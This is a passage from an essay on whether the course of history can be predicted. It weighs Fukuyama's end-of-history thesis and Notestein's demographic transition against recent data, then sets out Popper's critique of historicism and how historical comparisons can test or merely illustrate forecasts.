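Fukuyama was an official at the US State Department when he published the essay *The End of History?* in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He suggested that the world might be reaching "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. Fascism had been defeated in war, communism was losing believers, and he saw no other ideology that could claim as strongly to be valid everywhere. He gave the full argument in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992).

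Fukuyama proposed two forces that push history in one direction. The first is modern science. Scientific knowledge accumulates, and a state that ignores it risks defeat by one that uses it. His examples include the Ottoman Empire and Japan, whose rulers reformed their armies, schools and administrations under foreign pressure. He argued that science also makes economies more complex, and that central planners can't manage a complex economy as well as markets can. This argument supports capitalism, but Fukuyama admitted that it doesn't establish democracy, since an authoritarian government could run a market economy and might even make it grow faster.

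Fukuyama needed a second force, the desire for recognition, to explain democracy. People want others to acknowledge their worth as human beings, and some will risk their lives for it. He took this idea from Hegel, as interpreted by the Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève. In their account, a master gets recognition only from slaves, whose opinion he doesn't value, while the slaves get none. Liberal democracy resolves this by giving every citizen the same rights. He thought the desire for recognition was why increasingly prosperous people in countries such as Spain and South Korea had demanded political freedom as well as wealth.

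The second force, the desire for recognition, is less reliable than Fukuyama's main argument requires. As he discussed, people may also seek recognition for their nation or religion at the expense of others. He also worried that comfortable citizens of a democracy, the "last men" of his title, might become so bored with equality that they would start history again.

Fukuyama wrote in 1989 that conflict would continue and that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas, though critics often accuse him of predicting an end to wars and crises. His thesis required only that societies stop claiming to represent a higher form of society, not that all of them become successful liberal democracies. But he expected practice to follow ideas in the long run. In his 1992 book he counted 3 liberal democracies in 1790, 13 in 1900, 25 in 1919, 13 in 1940, 36 in 1960, 30 in 1975 and 61 in 1990. He argued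 that the long-term rise mattered more than the two declines.

The rise continued for some time after he wrote. The largest dataset on the subject comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that combines the judgements of more than 4,000 experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to count 36 democracies fifty years ago and 87 at the end of 2025. But all of the report's main measures have fallen from their peaks.

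| V-Dem measure | Peak | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of democracies | 95 (2016) | 87 |
| Number of liberal democracies | 45 (2009) | 31 |
| Average democracy score, counting each country equally | 0.41 (2012) | 10% below the peak, back to the level of 1995 |
| Average democracy score, weighted by population | 0.39 (2003) | 30% below the peak, back to the level of 1978 |

Borderline governments are hard to classify, and Nord and colleagues estimate that the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. A fall from 95 to 87 is therefore weak evidence of a decline by itself, and the fall in the average scores is better evidence. They also find 44 countries becoming more autocratic and only 18 becoming more democratic. In 2005, 12 were becoming more autocratic and 27 more democratic.

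The figures look much worse when measured by population. According to Nord and colleagues, the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to 26 per cent in 2025. A large part of this fall comes from a single judgement about India. Our World in Data puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and counts India's 1.4 billion people among those who lost them.

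Ratings of political rights and civil liberties by Freedom House, an American organisation, show the same contrast. *NEW REPORT* (2026) records a twentieth consecutive year of global decline in freedom, with 21 per cent of people now living in countries rated Free, compared with 46 per cent two decades ago. Yet the number of countries rated Free has barely changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88 today, and 76 of the original 87 have stayed Free throughout. Most established democracies have therefore survived, while many partly free countries have moved away from democracy. Of the 59 rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 have dropped to Not Free and 9 have risen to Free.

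The United States is a particular problem for Fukuyama's argument because it is one of the cases he based it on. Nord and colleagues classify it as an electoral democracy but, for the first time in over fifty years, not as a liberal one. Freedom House still rates it Free, but gives it 81 points out of 100, its lowest score since the organisation began publishing scores in 2002. If liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition better than any alternative, its citizens should have little reason to give it up. Fukuyama had already offered boredom as one explanation for why they might, but it is hard to tell whether voters are acting out of boredom or anger.

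A defender could answer that his claim was about ideas. The most common type of government is now what V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy, in which the ruler holds multiparty elections that aren't free or fair. There are 57 of these, and their rulers' use of elections suggests that they have no other widely accepted way to justify their power. But this evidence has weakened. Nord and colleagues find that the number of closed autocracies, which don't hold even this kind of election for their top offices, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

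Fukuyama's argument about science and economic growth has held up better than his argument about the desire for recognition. Foundation for American Innovation's *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024) quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who argues that societies have converged on a market economy and a bureaucratic state. China has both and is not a democracy. That outcome is consistent with what Fukuyama said about science and economic growth, but it leaves the desire for recognition as the only one of his two forces that could produce democracy, and over the past two decades it has not done so.

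Fukuyama has revised the argument several times. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he wrote that history could not end while science continued, because biotechnology might change the human nature on which his theory relied. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) he put more weight on competent government and the rule of law, which take a long time to build, and argued that the institutions of established democracies, including the United States, can decay. He returned to the original claim in a 2022 article for *The Atlantic*, arguing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's handling of Covid-19 had exposed the weaknesses of one-man rule, but that liberal democracy would not recover unless people were willing to fight for it.

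In his 2025 *Persuasion* essay *It's the Internet, Stupid*, Francis Fukuyama went through the usual explanations for the rise of populism and concluded that the internet was the most important. This is a substantial change from 1992, when he treated technology as a force that moved countries towards market economies and, by creating an educated middle class, indirectly towards democracy. If the same force can also undermine established democracies, we can't predict which way politics will go just from knowing that technology will advance.

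Like Leontief's forecast, Fukuyama's has no date, so the present decline could still turn out to be a third temporary dip in his series.

### The demographic transition

In his 1945 essay *Population: The Long View*, Notestein, who directed the Office of Population Research at Princeton, described a change that western Europe and North America had largely completed. At first, birth and death rates are both high and the population grows slowly. Then better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths while births remain high, so the population grows quickly. Eventually births fall too, and growth slows. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

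Notestein explained why births fall later than deaths. Nearly everyone wants to live longer, so people readily accept whatever reduces deaths. Religion, law and family custom support high fertility because they developed when societies needed many births to survive, and they change slowly. In an industrial city, however, children cost more and work less, parents want to educate them, and women have other things to do besides raising a large family. Notestein expected the rest of the world to go through the same change as it modernised.

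He projected a world population of about 3.3 billion in 2000. It was actually about 6.1 billion, largely because death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America fell much faster than he had expected. He also described Western populations as close to decline, just before the baby boom raised their birth rates for nearly two decades.

Princeton researchers later also found problems with the mechanism. From 1963, Ansley Coale and his colleagues in the European Fertility Project collected records from several hundred European provinces. They dated the start of each province's decline to when fertility within marriage had fallen by 10 per cent. If industrialisation caused the decline, the provinces should have been at roughly similar levels of economic development when their declines began.

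*The Decline of Fertility in Europe* (1986), the summary volume of the Princeton European Fertility Project, concluded that societies did not have to cross an economic threshold before their fertility began to fall. The decline began in France in about 1800, when most people there still farmed, and in England in about 1890, a century after its industrial revolution. Hungary's decline began at about the same time as England's, although roughly seven in ten working Hungarian men were in agriculture, compared with fewer than two in ten in England. Fertility tended to start falling at the same time in provinces that shared a language or culture. In Belgium, it differed between French-speaking and Dutch-speaking villages with similar economies.

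John Brown and Timothy Guinnane objected in 2007 that provinces were too large a unit because each one mixed towns and villages that behaved differently. They also argued that the project's statistical methods tended to hide the effects of economic change. Their criticism means income and employment may still matter, but it doesn't restore a single threshold that forecasters could use to predict when the next country will begin.

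Despite this, Notestein was right about the direction of fertility. Università Cattolica (2025) reports a UN estimate of about 5 children per woman worldwide in the 1960s. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024. Fertility has fallen in poor countries as well as rich ones. Menozzi, Spoorenberg and Bassarsky (2024), of the UN's population division, write that all populations are following a similar path towards longer lives and smaller families.

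Many later demographers also expected fertility to stop falling at around 2.1 children per woman. This is the replacement level, at which each generation is about as large as the one before it, assuming low death rates and no migration. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the UN's central projections assumed that fertility would settle near this level. The demographic transition would then have ended in a stable population with few births and few deaths. In 1986, the demographers Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa instead proposed that many countries were entering a "second demographic transition", with lasting low birth rates and more varied kinds of family.

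Lesthaeghe and van de Kaa were closer to the truth. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, fertility in 2024 was below the replacement level of 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to 68 per cent of the world's people. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Countries that fall well below replacement have also tended to stay there. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) reports that this is especially true once the rate reaches 1.5 or less, and that government incentives have raised it only slightly.

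For a while there was some evidence of a recovery in fertility. In 2009 Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari reported in *Nature* that fertility fell as countries developed but rose again at the highest levels of development. The Nordic countries seemed to fit this pattern. But Finland's fertility rate then fell from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.26 in 2023, while the country remained among the most developed. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois conclude in a 2026 commentary, summarised by the research institute IIASA, that the available data don't support the expectation of a rebound.

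UN DESA now expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The population will keep growing for decades after fertility has fallen because so many people are young. Even if each woman has only two children, births will outnumber deaths while large generations are of childbearing age and the generations reaching old age are small. This effect accounts for 79 per cent of the growth that UN DESA expects by 2054.

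Some economists think the peak will come much sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts it in 2056. *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, from the Russian news site Псковская Лента Новостей, reports that the economists found a long-term downward trend in 219 of the 236 countries they analysed, with no sign yet that it was ending in any. They put fertility in 2025 at 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. Mexico's rate was 1.51, slightly below that of non-Hispanic white women in the United States, although Mexican income per person was only about 28 per cent of the American level. Anyone who expected low fertility to be a consequence of wealth would find these figures striking. However, the 2056 date assumes that present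 trends will continue, and forecasters were once confident that fertility would level off at 2.1.

### Why the direction was easier to forecast than the endpoint

Notestein's forecast of falling fertility has passed a much harder test than either of the others. Most of the countries where fertility has fallen began their decline after 1945, so he could not have picked them to fit his forecast. They include rich and poor countries, democracies and dictatorships, and their people follow most of the world's religions. This is a strong record, even though there is no agreed account of when a decline begins.

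The decline in fertility is also hard for any one person to reverse. A president can close newspapers or cancel an election within weeks, but can't so easily change the decisions of millions of couples. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu tried in 1966, when he banned most abortions in a country where contraceptives were scarce. Within a year, fertility jumped from about 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman. Couples then found ways around the ban, and by the early 1980s the rate was back to about 2, even though the ban was still in force.

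Gerschenkron's point that earlier cases change the conditions for latecomers applies here too, but these changes mostly pushed later countries further in the direction Notestein had forecast. Countries that began the transition later could use vaccines, antibiotics and contraceptives that earlier ones had developed, so their death rates, and often their birth rates, fell faster than Europe's had.

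None of this implies that fertility should settle at the replacement level of 2.1. Nobody has found an equilibrium there like the known one for the ice in the sealed flask. Parents may consider housing costs, the career one of them would interrupt or how many children their friends have, but hardly anyone decides to have a third child because the national average has fallen below 2.1. These pressures can therefore keep reducing fertility below that level.

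*Replacement Fertility* (2024) points out that people who feared overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s shared an underlying worry with people who fear depopulation today, that nothing keeps fertility at replacement. The earlier predictions of disaster failed because fertility fell, but the people who made them may have been right about that. A shrinking population might eventually make houses cheaper or governments more generous, and couples might respond by having more children. *Long-term population projections* (2024) includes scenarios in which fertility recovers and others in which it stays low. No country has yet recovered from very low fertility to replacement, so there is no past case from which to estimate how likely a recovery is.

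## Can the course of history be predicted at all?

Notestein correctly forecast that fertility would fall in most of the world, but later demographers were wrong about where the decline would stop. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people who look for laws of history are bound to make such mistakes. In *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1957) calls the belief in historical destiny pure superstition and says that no rational method can predict the course of human history.

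Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should aim to predict history by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath it. He attributed this view to Marx, the French sociologist Auguste Comte and the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, among others. He first published *The Poverty of Historicism* as journal articles in 1944 and 1945. By the time it came out as an English book in 1957, he had decided that it showed only that historicism was an unproductive method, so he added a preface with a separate argument that he considered a refutation.

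### Why a trend is not a law

In sections 27 and 28 of the book, Popper reasons roughly as follows:

1. A law covers every case in which certain conditions hold, and scientists have to test it on new cases before they rely on it.
2. Human history is a single process, so there are no new cases on which to test a supposed law of its overall direction.
3. A statement that history has moved in some direction therefore describes a trend in one process and is not a law.
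4. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.
5. So the trend alone gives us no reason to expect history to keep moving the same way.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes a passage in which Popper illustrates the second premise with a caterpillar. However carefully we watch a single caterpillar develop, we can't predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict it because they have seen what happened to other caterpillars, but we have no other human history to compare with ours.

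Popper illustrates the role of conditions with a thread that can carry only one pound. If someone hangs two pounds on it, it breaks. To predict this, we need a law about threads of that kind, but we also need to know what this thread is made of and how much is hanging from it. Popper calls such facts initial conditions. The law by itself doesn't imply that any thread will ever break.

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, which encouraged people to hope for similar predictions about history. Popper replied that the solar system is a special case, because it is almost isolated and its planets keep repeating the same motions. He imagined astronomers discovering that all the planets were gradually approaching the sun. Newton's laws could explain this if the space between the planets contained a gas that slowed them down. Astronomers could then use the trend to make predictions, but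 only while they had reason to think the gas was still there.

Popper called this an explained trend and did not object to forecasts based on one. He criticised Mill for expecting a general tendency towards "a better and happier state" to follow from the laws of psychology, whatever the circumstances. Popper called such a forecast an unconditional prophecy, and contrasted it with a conditional prediction of what will happen if certain conditions hold.

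The wording of a forecast doesn't settle whether it is conditional. An astronomer who predicts the date of an eclipse mentions no conditions, but could list them if asked (for example, that no large body enters the solar system) and has good evidence that they will hold. Someone who forecasts communism or worldwide liberal democracy may also have conditions in mind, but would need similar evidence that they will hold.

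### Regularities in history

The second premise is true of human history as a whole, but not of everything in it. There have been many famines, revolutions and declines in fertility, so researchers can test a generalisation about any of these on new cases. The historian Arnold Toynbee tried to do the same for entire civilisations by comparing more than twenty of them. Popper objected that anyone who already believes civilisations have a life cycle will find confirmation of it nearly everywhere. That is a good reason to distrust loosely described cases, but not a claim like Notestein's, which dozens of countries could have contradicted. Popper's first argument is therefore strongest against forecasts about humanity as a whole, such as the forecast of world communism.

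Popper accepted economic theories that predict what will happen under given conditions, and such theories need regularities to work with. The American Marxist George Novack nevertheless accused him of denying that history has any. In *Positivism And Marxism In Sociology*, Novack points out that people used the hand-axe as their main tool for over a quarter of a million years, and that millions of people now go to work for wages every week, but Popper did not deny facts like these.

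One of Novack's own examples supports Popper. Kings ruled most civilisations for several thousand years, and then monarchy became rare within a few centuries. Novack explains that the conditions for its survival had disappeared. A forecaster in 1700 who treated the long record of monarchy as a law would have been badly wrong about the next three centuries.

In *Looking Forward*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm makes a more modest claim for prediction. He argues that a society's structure restricts what can happen in it and makes some outcomes more probable than others. For example, a country where nine in ten people must farm to feed everyone can't send half its young adults to university. Popper could accept this, since he thought natural laws also work by excluding possibilities. But excluding some futures may still leave many, and an endpoint forecast has to pick one.

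### The growth of knowledge

The argument in the 1957 preface would apply even if history did repeat itself to some extent. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.

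Few people would dispute the first premise. In defence of the second, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a line that the blogger naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and has then already invented it.

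Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof, but said he had given one elsewhere. He claimed to have shown that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to predict a result, the predictor would have to work it out, and would then already have it. He thought the same was true of a society of predictors. The proof doesn't assume that the world is random, because it is supposed to hold even for a machine that follows fixed rules.

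Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. In the same preface, Popper says he has ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This leaves a lot to predict, including much of population growth. Most of the growth that the UN expects by 2054 comes from the large number of people who are already young, and only a drastic discovery would change it much.

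McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, notices another gap in Popper's argument. The first premise is about human knowledge in general, but the second is only about scientific knowledge. McDonough thinks the argument therefore refutes Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive sense of destiny when he predicted the decline of the West. This is logically correct, but it doesn't help Spengler much, because readers who lack his intuition can't check whether that intuition is right.

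### Predicting that someone will find a solution

A more serious difficulty for Popper is that we can sometimes predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how they will solve it. Before a calculator multiplies two large even numbers, we know that the answer will be divisible by four, even though we don't know the answer. Similarly, MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would eventually find an easier way to move heavy loads. This prediction doesn't include the idea of the wheel, so making it doesn't amount to inventing the wheel.

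McDonough's main example of unforeseeable knowledge concerns Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. McDonough says Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. But the Marquis de Condorcet, in a book published in 1795, had already predicted that a small area of land would come to produce far more food and that people would eventually choose to limit births, although he knew nothing of synthetic fertiliser or the contraceptive pill. He also expected inequality between nations to disappear, which has not happened, so his success with food and births doesn't show that he had a reliable method.

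Forecasts like Condorcet's can also fail. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades scientists would find a controlled way to release energy from nuclear fusion. Nobody had a method for doing this at the time, and seventy years later no power station runs on fusion. By contrast, the scientists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 already had a method that worked on short stretches of DNA and had to make it cheaper and faster. They planned to finish within fifteen years and announced in 2003 that they had, using much faster machines than they had at the start.

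So Popper's second argument rules out detailed forecasts of a discovery, though not every forecast of one. This matters because the consequences often depend on the details. Someone who knew in 1900 that a much more powerful source of energy would be found could not have inferred that it would first be used in a bomb, or that only a few governments would be able to build one.

A forecast can influence the event it predicts once people know about it. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy helps to bring about the murder it foretells. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own forecast by publishing it, since capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and correct them. Some evidence for this comes from Germany, where in the 1880s Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance for workers, partly to draw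 them away from the socialists. But a forecast can also lead people to try to make it come true, as Marx's did, so we can't assume that publishing one makes the outcome less likely.

### Replies from Marxists and quantitative historians

Novack answered the charge of prophecy by arguing that Marxist forecasts are conditional. His best example is Trotsky's analysis of Germany after the crash of 1929. Trotsky argued that the Weimar Republic could not survive, and that either the workers would take power or the fascists would defeat them. The outcome would depend on whether the divided workers' parties adopted the right policies. He warned that the Nazis in power would crush the labour movement and attack the Soviet Union, and they did both.

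That was an impressive forecast, and Popper was wrong if he thought no Marxist made conditional ones. But Novack picked it because it came true. In 1938 Trotsky also predicted that the programme of his new organisation, the Fourth International, would guide millions of people within ten years, and it never came close. The condition about the right policies is also hard to check in advance. If the workers had followed Trotsky's advice and lost, a supporter could have said that their leaders had applied it badly. A conditional prediction is testable only if people can tell whether the condition held without looking at the outcome.

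Novack was also confident that capitalism would end. He compared it to a person, whose death is avoidable on any particular day but inevitable in the long run. We know that people inevitably die because we have seen billions of deaths and understand the biology, but we have no similar evidence about economic systems. Even if capitalism does end, that doesn't determine what will replace it. Novack thought that an outcome becomes more probable, and eventually necessary, as the conditions for it accumulate. He observed that countries on three continents had already overthrown capitalism, but most of them have since brought back private ownership on a large scale.

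Novack's argument was stronger when he held Popper to his own standards. Popper had written that revolutionary methods "can only make things worse", and Novack cited the American Revolution as a counterexample. Popper's claim covers every revolution, so a single beneficial one is enough to refute it. It isn't a prophecy, though, because it doesn't say that a revolution will happen.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse objected to the political purpose of Popper's book. Popper dedicated it to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny, and he later called it part of his "war effort", as *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984) points out. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) describes Popper as linking the idea that society is a whole with its own laws to the idea of totalitarian control over it. Marcuse thought that totalitarian states had economic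 and political causes, which a logical refutation of historicism would not change. Popper's arguments about prediction don't depend on this dispute, because whether a belief is dangerous doesn't determine whether it is true.

Marcuse also asked who had ever held the theory that Popper was attacking. Popper's introduction gives this complaint some support. He says there that he constructed arguments for historicism which, as far as he knew, no historicist had put forward, in order to make the position worth attacking. His description fits Marx's claim that capitalist property can only turn into social property, but it doesn't fit Marx's letter about Russia, in which Marx denied having a theory of a path that every people must follow.

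Some historians now try to make the kind of prediction Popper allowed. The best known is Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them on historical data, an approach he calls cliodynamics. In a passage quoted by naimisha_forest, Turchin distinguishes scientific prediction, which is used to test a theory, from prophecy, an unconditional statement about the future.

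In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. His model multiplies three quantities:

political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state.

Turchin estimates the three components of his model from figures such as real wages, the number of graduates competing for top positions, and public debt. Because the model multiplies the components, stress stays low if any one of them is close to zero. He also wrote that governments could avert the crisis, for example by taxing the rich more heavily, so his forecast was conditional.

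In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased sharply in the United States and the western European countries they examined. Turchin's forecast had a date and could have been wrong, so it is better evidence than most of the forecasts Popper criticised. But it is only one success, and Turchin helped to assess it. He had also pointed to earlier American peaks of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and three peaks are too few to establish a fifty-year cycle. His work shows that quantitative historians can make testable predictions about the next decade, but he doesn't claim to know where history will end.

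### The Singularity between prediction and prophecy

In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's ideas to the Singularity that Vinge forecast. He writes that many writers treat the Singularity both as the inevitable result of progress in computing and as the natural consequence of broader patterns in human knowledge or history. He places speculation about it on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and "prophecy".

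Popper used the example of a typhoon to distinguish prophecy from technological prediction. He called a forecast that a typhoon is coming a prophecy, because we can prepare for the typhoon but can't prevent it. If an engineer tells us how to build a shelter that will withstand the typhoon, that is a technological prediction, because it gives the steps for achieving a particular result.

Silcox puts the Singularity in between because people regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a reflection of the permanent limits of human reason. An engineer who says a certain design would produce a more capable machine is making a technological prediction, which others can test by building the machine. Someone who says that such machines will arrive whatever we do, and will then change the world in ways we can't understand, is treating them more like a typhoon, even though people would have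 to build them.

The Singularity is also an unusual target for Popper's second argument. Anyone who forecasts machines that know far more than people already accepts that we can't say now what those machines will know. The forecaster can still predict their arrival, as Bhabha predicted fusion power, with the same risk of being wrong. But the forecaster can't consistently claim that the machines' thinking will be beyond human understanding and then describe in detail what they will decide. Silcox discusses fiction by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling, and argues that imagining life among intellectually superior AIs calls for even more doubt than Popper had about our ability to understand our own history.

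### Stating the conditions

Neither of Popper's arguments shows that long-term trends are impossible to forecast, but together they require the forecaster to explain what a trend depends on and why those conditions will last. Popper recommended trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear. He thought historicists were too attached to their favourite trends to do this, and called their failing "a poverty of imagination".

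Popper's example was Marx's claim that capitalists keep accumulating means of production such as factories and machines. Popper said we should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. The world's population was growing fast when he wrote that, and such a decline may have seemed remote. It is less remote now that most people live in countries with fertility below the replacement level.

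The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about technological progress in a 2022 paper. In his model, new ideas come from people, so a growing population can keep producing progress. If the population shrinks steadily instead, progress slows until living standards stop rising. A simple sum shows why. Suppose that each generation has half as many researchers as the one before, and that each researcher produces the same number of ideas. If the present generation produces 100 ideas, all later generations together will produce

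50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100.

However long people go on doing research, they will never add more than another 100 ideas.

Progress could continue if birth rates recovered, a larger share of people became researchers, or machines did more of the research. A forecaster can investigate each of these conditions, some of which are trends that depend on further conditions.

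## When does a historical comparison test a forecast, and when does it only illustrate it?

Popper asked forecasters to imagine circumstances in which their favourite trends would disappear. A similar question helps with historical comparisons: what would the past have had to look like to count against the forecast? If the forecaster would have found a suitable case however history had turned out, the comparison only illustrates the forecast. It tests the forecast if it could have come out against it. It then counts for as much as its result is likelier if the claim is true than if the claim is false. In the form of Bayes' theorem,

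odds after the comparison = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false).

Suppose someone claims that when a machine can do a job more cheaply, the number of people doing that job always falls, and cites five occupations that shrank. Before hearing about these cases, we think the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, all five occupations were bound to shrink. If it is false, assume that each had a 50 per cent chance of shrinking anyway. How strongly the five cases support the claim then depends on how they were chosen.

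| Where the five cases came from | Chance of five fits if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster searched for cases that fit | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Independent cases, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| Five cases that share one cause | 100% | 50% | 67% |

An ordinary search is enough to produce the 95 per cent in the top row. Even if the claim is false, someone who looks through fifteen or sixteen occupations has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least five that shrank. The five examples are almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so they raise the probability that it is true only from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent.

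A more careful forecaster could draw five occupations at random from an old census before looking up what became of them. If each had an even chance of shrinking by luck, the chance that all five did is 1 in 32, so the odds become 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. But if all five were jobs in one town whose only mill had closed, they would have shrunk together whatever machines could do. They would then count as one case, and the odds would become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

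Someone who initially gave the claim only a 10 per cent chance would end up at about 78 per cent after the five random cases, not 97. The result also depends on how the claim is worded. A single occupation that grew would refute a claim containing the word "always". It would not necessarily refute a claim that employment falls in 80 per cent of such cases, but cases that fit would also support that claim less strongly. Five fits out of five would raise it from even odds to about 91 per cent, and four out of five to about 72.

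### Cases that share a cause

Anthropologists call the difficulty with the mill town Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs among roughly 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. He counted how often certain customs occurred together and inferred that societies pass through the same stages in the same order. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were independent of one another. If several had copied a custom from a neighbour or inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor was counting one event several times.

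Gerschenkron's objection to Rostow was that the cases were not independent, since each country that industrialised changed the conditions for the next. The same problem affects Novack's remark that countries on three continents had overthrown capitalism. Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and East Germany all acquired communist governments after 1945 while Soviet troops occupied them. Because military occupation was the common cause, the five countries provide little more evidence about where capitalism leads than one case would, and perhaps less. Critics of Marx face the same problem if they count the fall of these governments as five independent failures, since all five fell within months of each other in 1989, once it was clear that the Soviet Union would not use force to save them.

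### Choosing cases by how they ended

The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) what can go wrong when researchers select cases by the outcome they want to explain. Her first example was the belief that developing countries grow faster if their governments repress trade unions. Scholars drew this belief from five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), all of which had tightly controlled labour.

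Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent strikes) to 4 (no independent unions, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the full sample they accounted for 7 per cent, the relationship was slightly negative, and slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones.

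In that second comparison, regional specialists chose the East Asian countries because they knew them, not for their growth rates. But income per person grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in East Asia, compared with 2.2 in Latin America and 1.0 in Africa, so choosing countries by region was almost the same as choosing them by growth rate. Forecasters can make this mistake without meaning to cheat. For example, a list of inventions that several people made independently necessarily leaves out inventions that nobody made.

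A forecaster who uses a trend can also select on the outcome by stopping at a convenient year. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as rival groups learned that chasing each other's wage and price rises was futile. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in both 1958 and 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning, and hyperinflation followed in 1973. She attributed the two years of low inflation to a conservative president's stabilisation policy. The published version of her paper, *Selection Bias in Comparative Politics*, adds Raúl Prebisch's influential finding that the prices of raw materials were falling over the long term relative to those of manufactured goods. Later researchers who started and stopped in different years could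 not reproduce it.

### Three uses of comparative history

Theda Skocpol and Margaret Somers (1980), in *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*, distinguish three reasons why historians and sociologists compare societies, and only one of them is to test a theory.

Some scholars set out a theory and then go through a series of cases to show that it fits each one. S. N. Eisenstadt did this for bureaucratic empires from ancient Egypt to the Ottomans. Skocpol and Somers argue that such cases can clarify a theory but never validate it, however many there are, because the author chose them with the theory in mind and uses none of them as a control. They complain that one book told the same theoretical story for France, Germany and Italy when one country would have done as well.

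A historical comparison can test a forecast even if its author meant it only as an illustration, provided the author gives enough detail for readers to see where the case doesn't fit. Jeffery Paige's theory of rural conflict predicted different kinds of revolt for different farming systems, and he illustrated it with Peru, Angola and Vietnam. Because he told each country's story in full, critics, including Somers, could use his own material against him. Marx and Rostow went through their cases in much the same way, and Kuznets could check Rostow's account because Rostow had supplied dates and a threshold.

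Other scholars compare societies to bring out the differences between them. Clifford Geertz compared Islam in Morocco with Islam in Indonesia because the two countries had so little else in common. Such a contrast can show that a general theory claims too much. Marx's letter about Rome, for example, describes a society where dispossessed peasants and large fortunes did not lead to capitalism. According to Skocpol and Somers, however, these scholars often disclaim any theory while relying on one to decide what to include.

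The remaining use is causal analysis, which needs negative cases, where the outcome did not occur. The sociologist Barrington Moore noticed that Indian peasants had suffered about as much as Chinese peasants in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries without producing a massive revolutionary movement. Misery therefore can't be a sufficient cause of revolution, which undermines any forecast of revolution based on misery alone.

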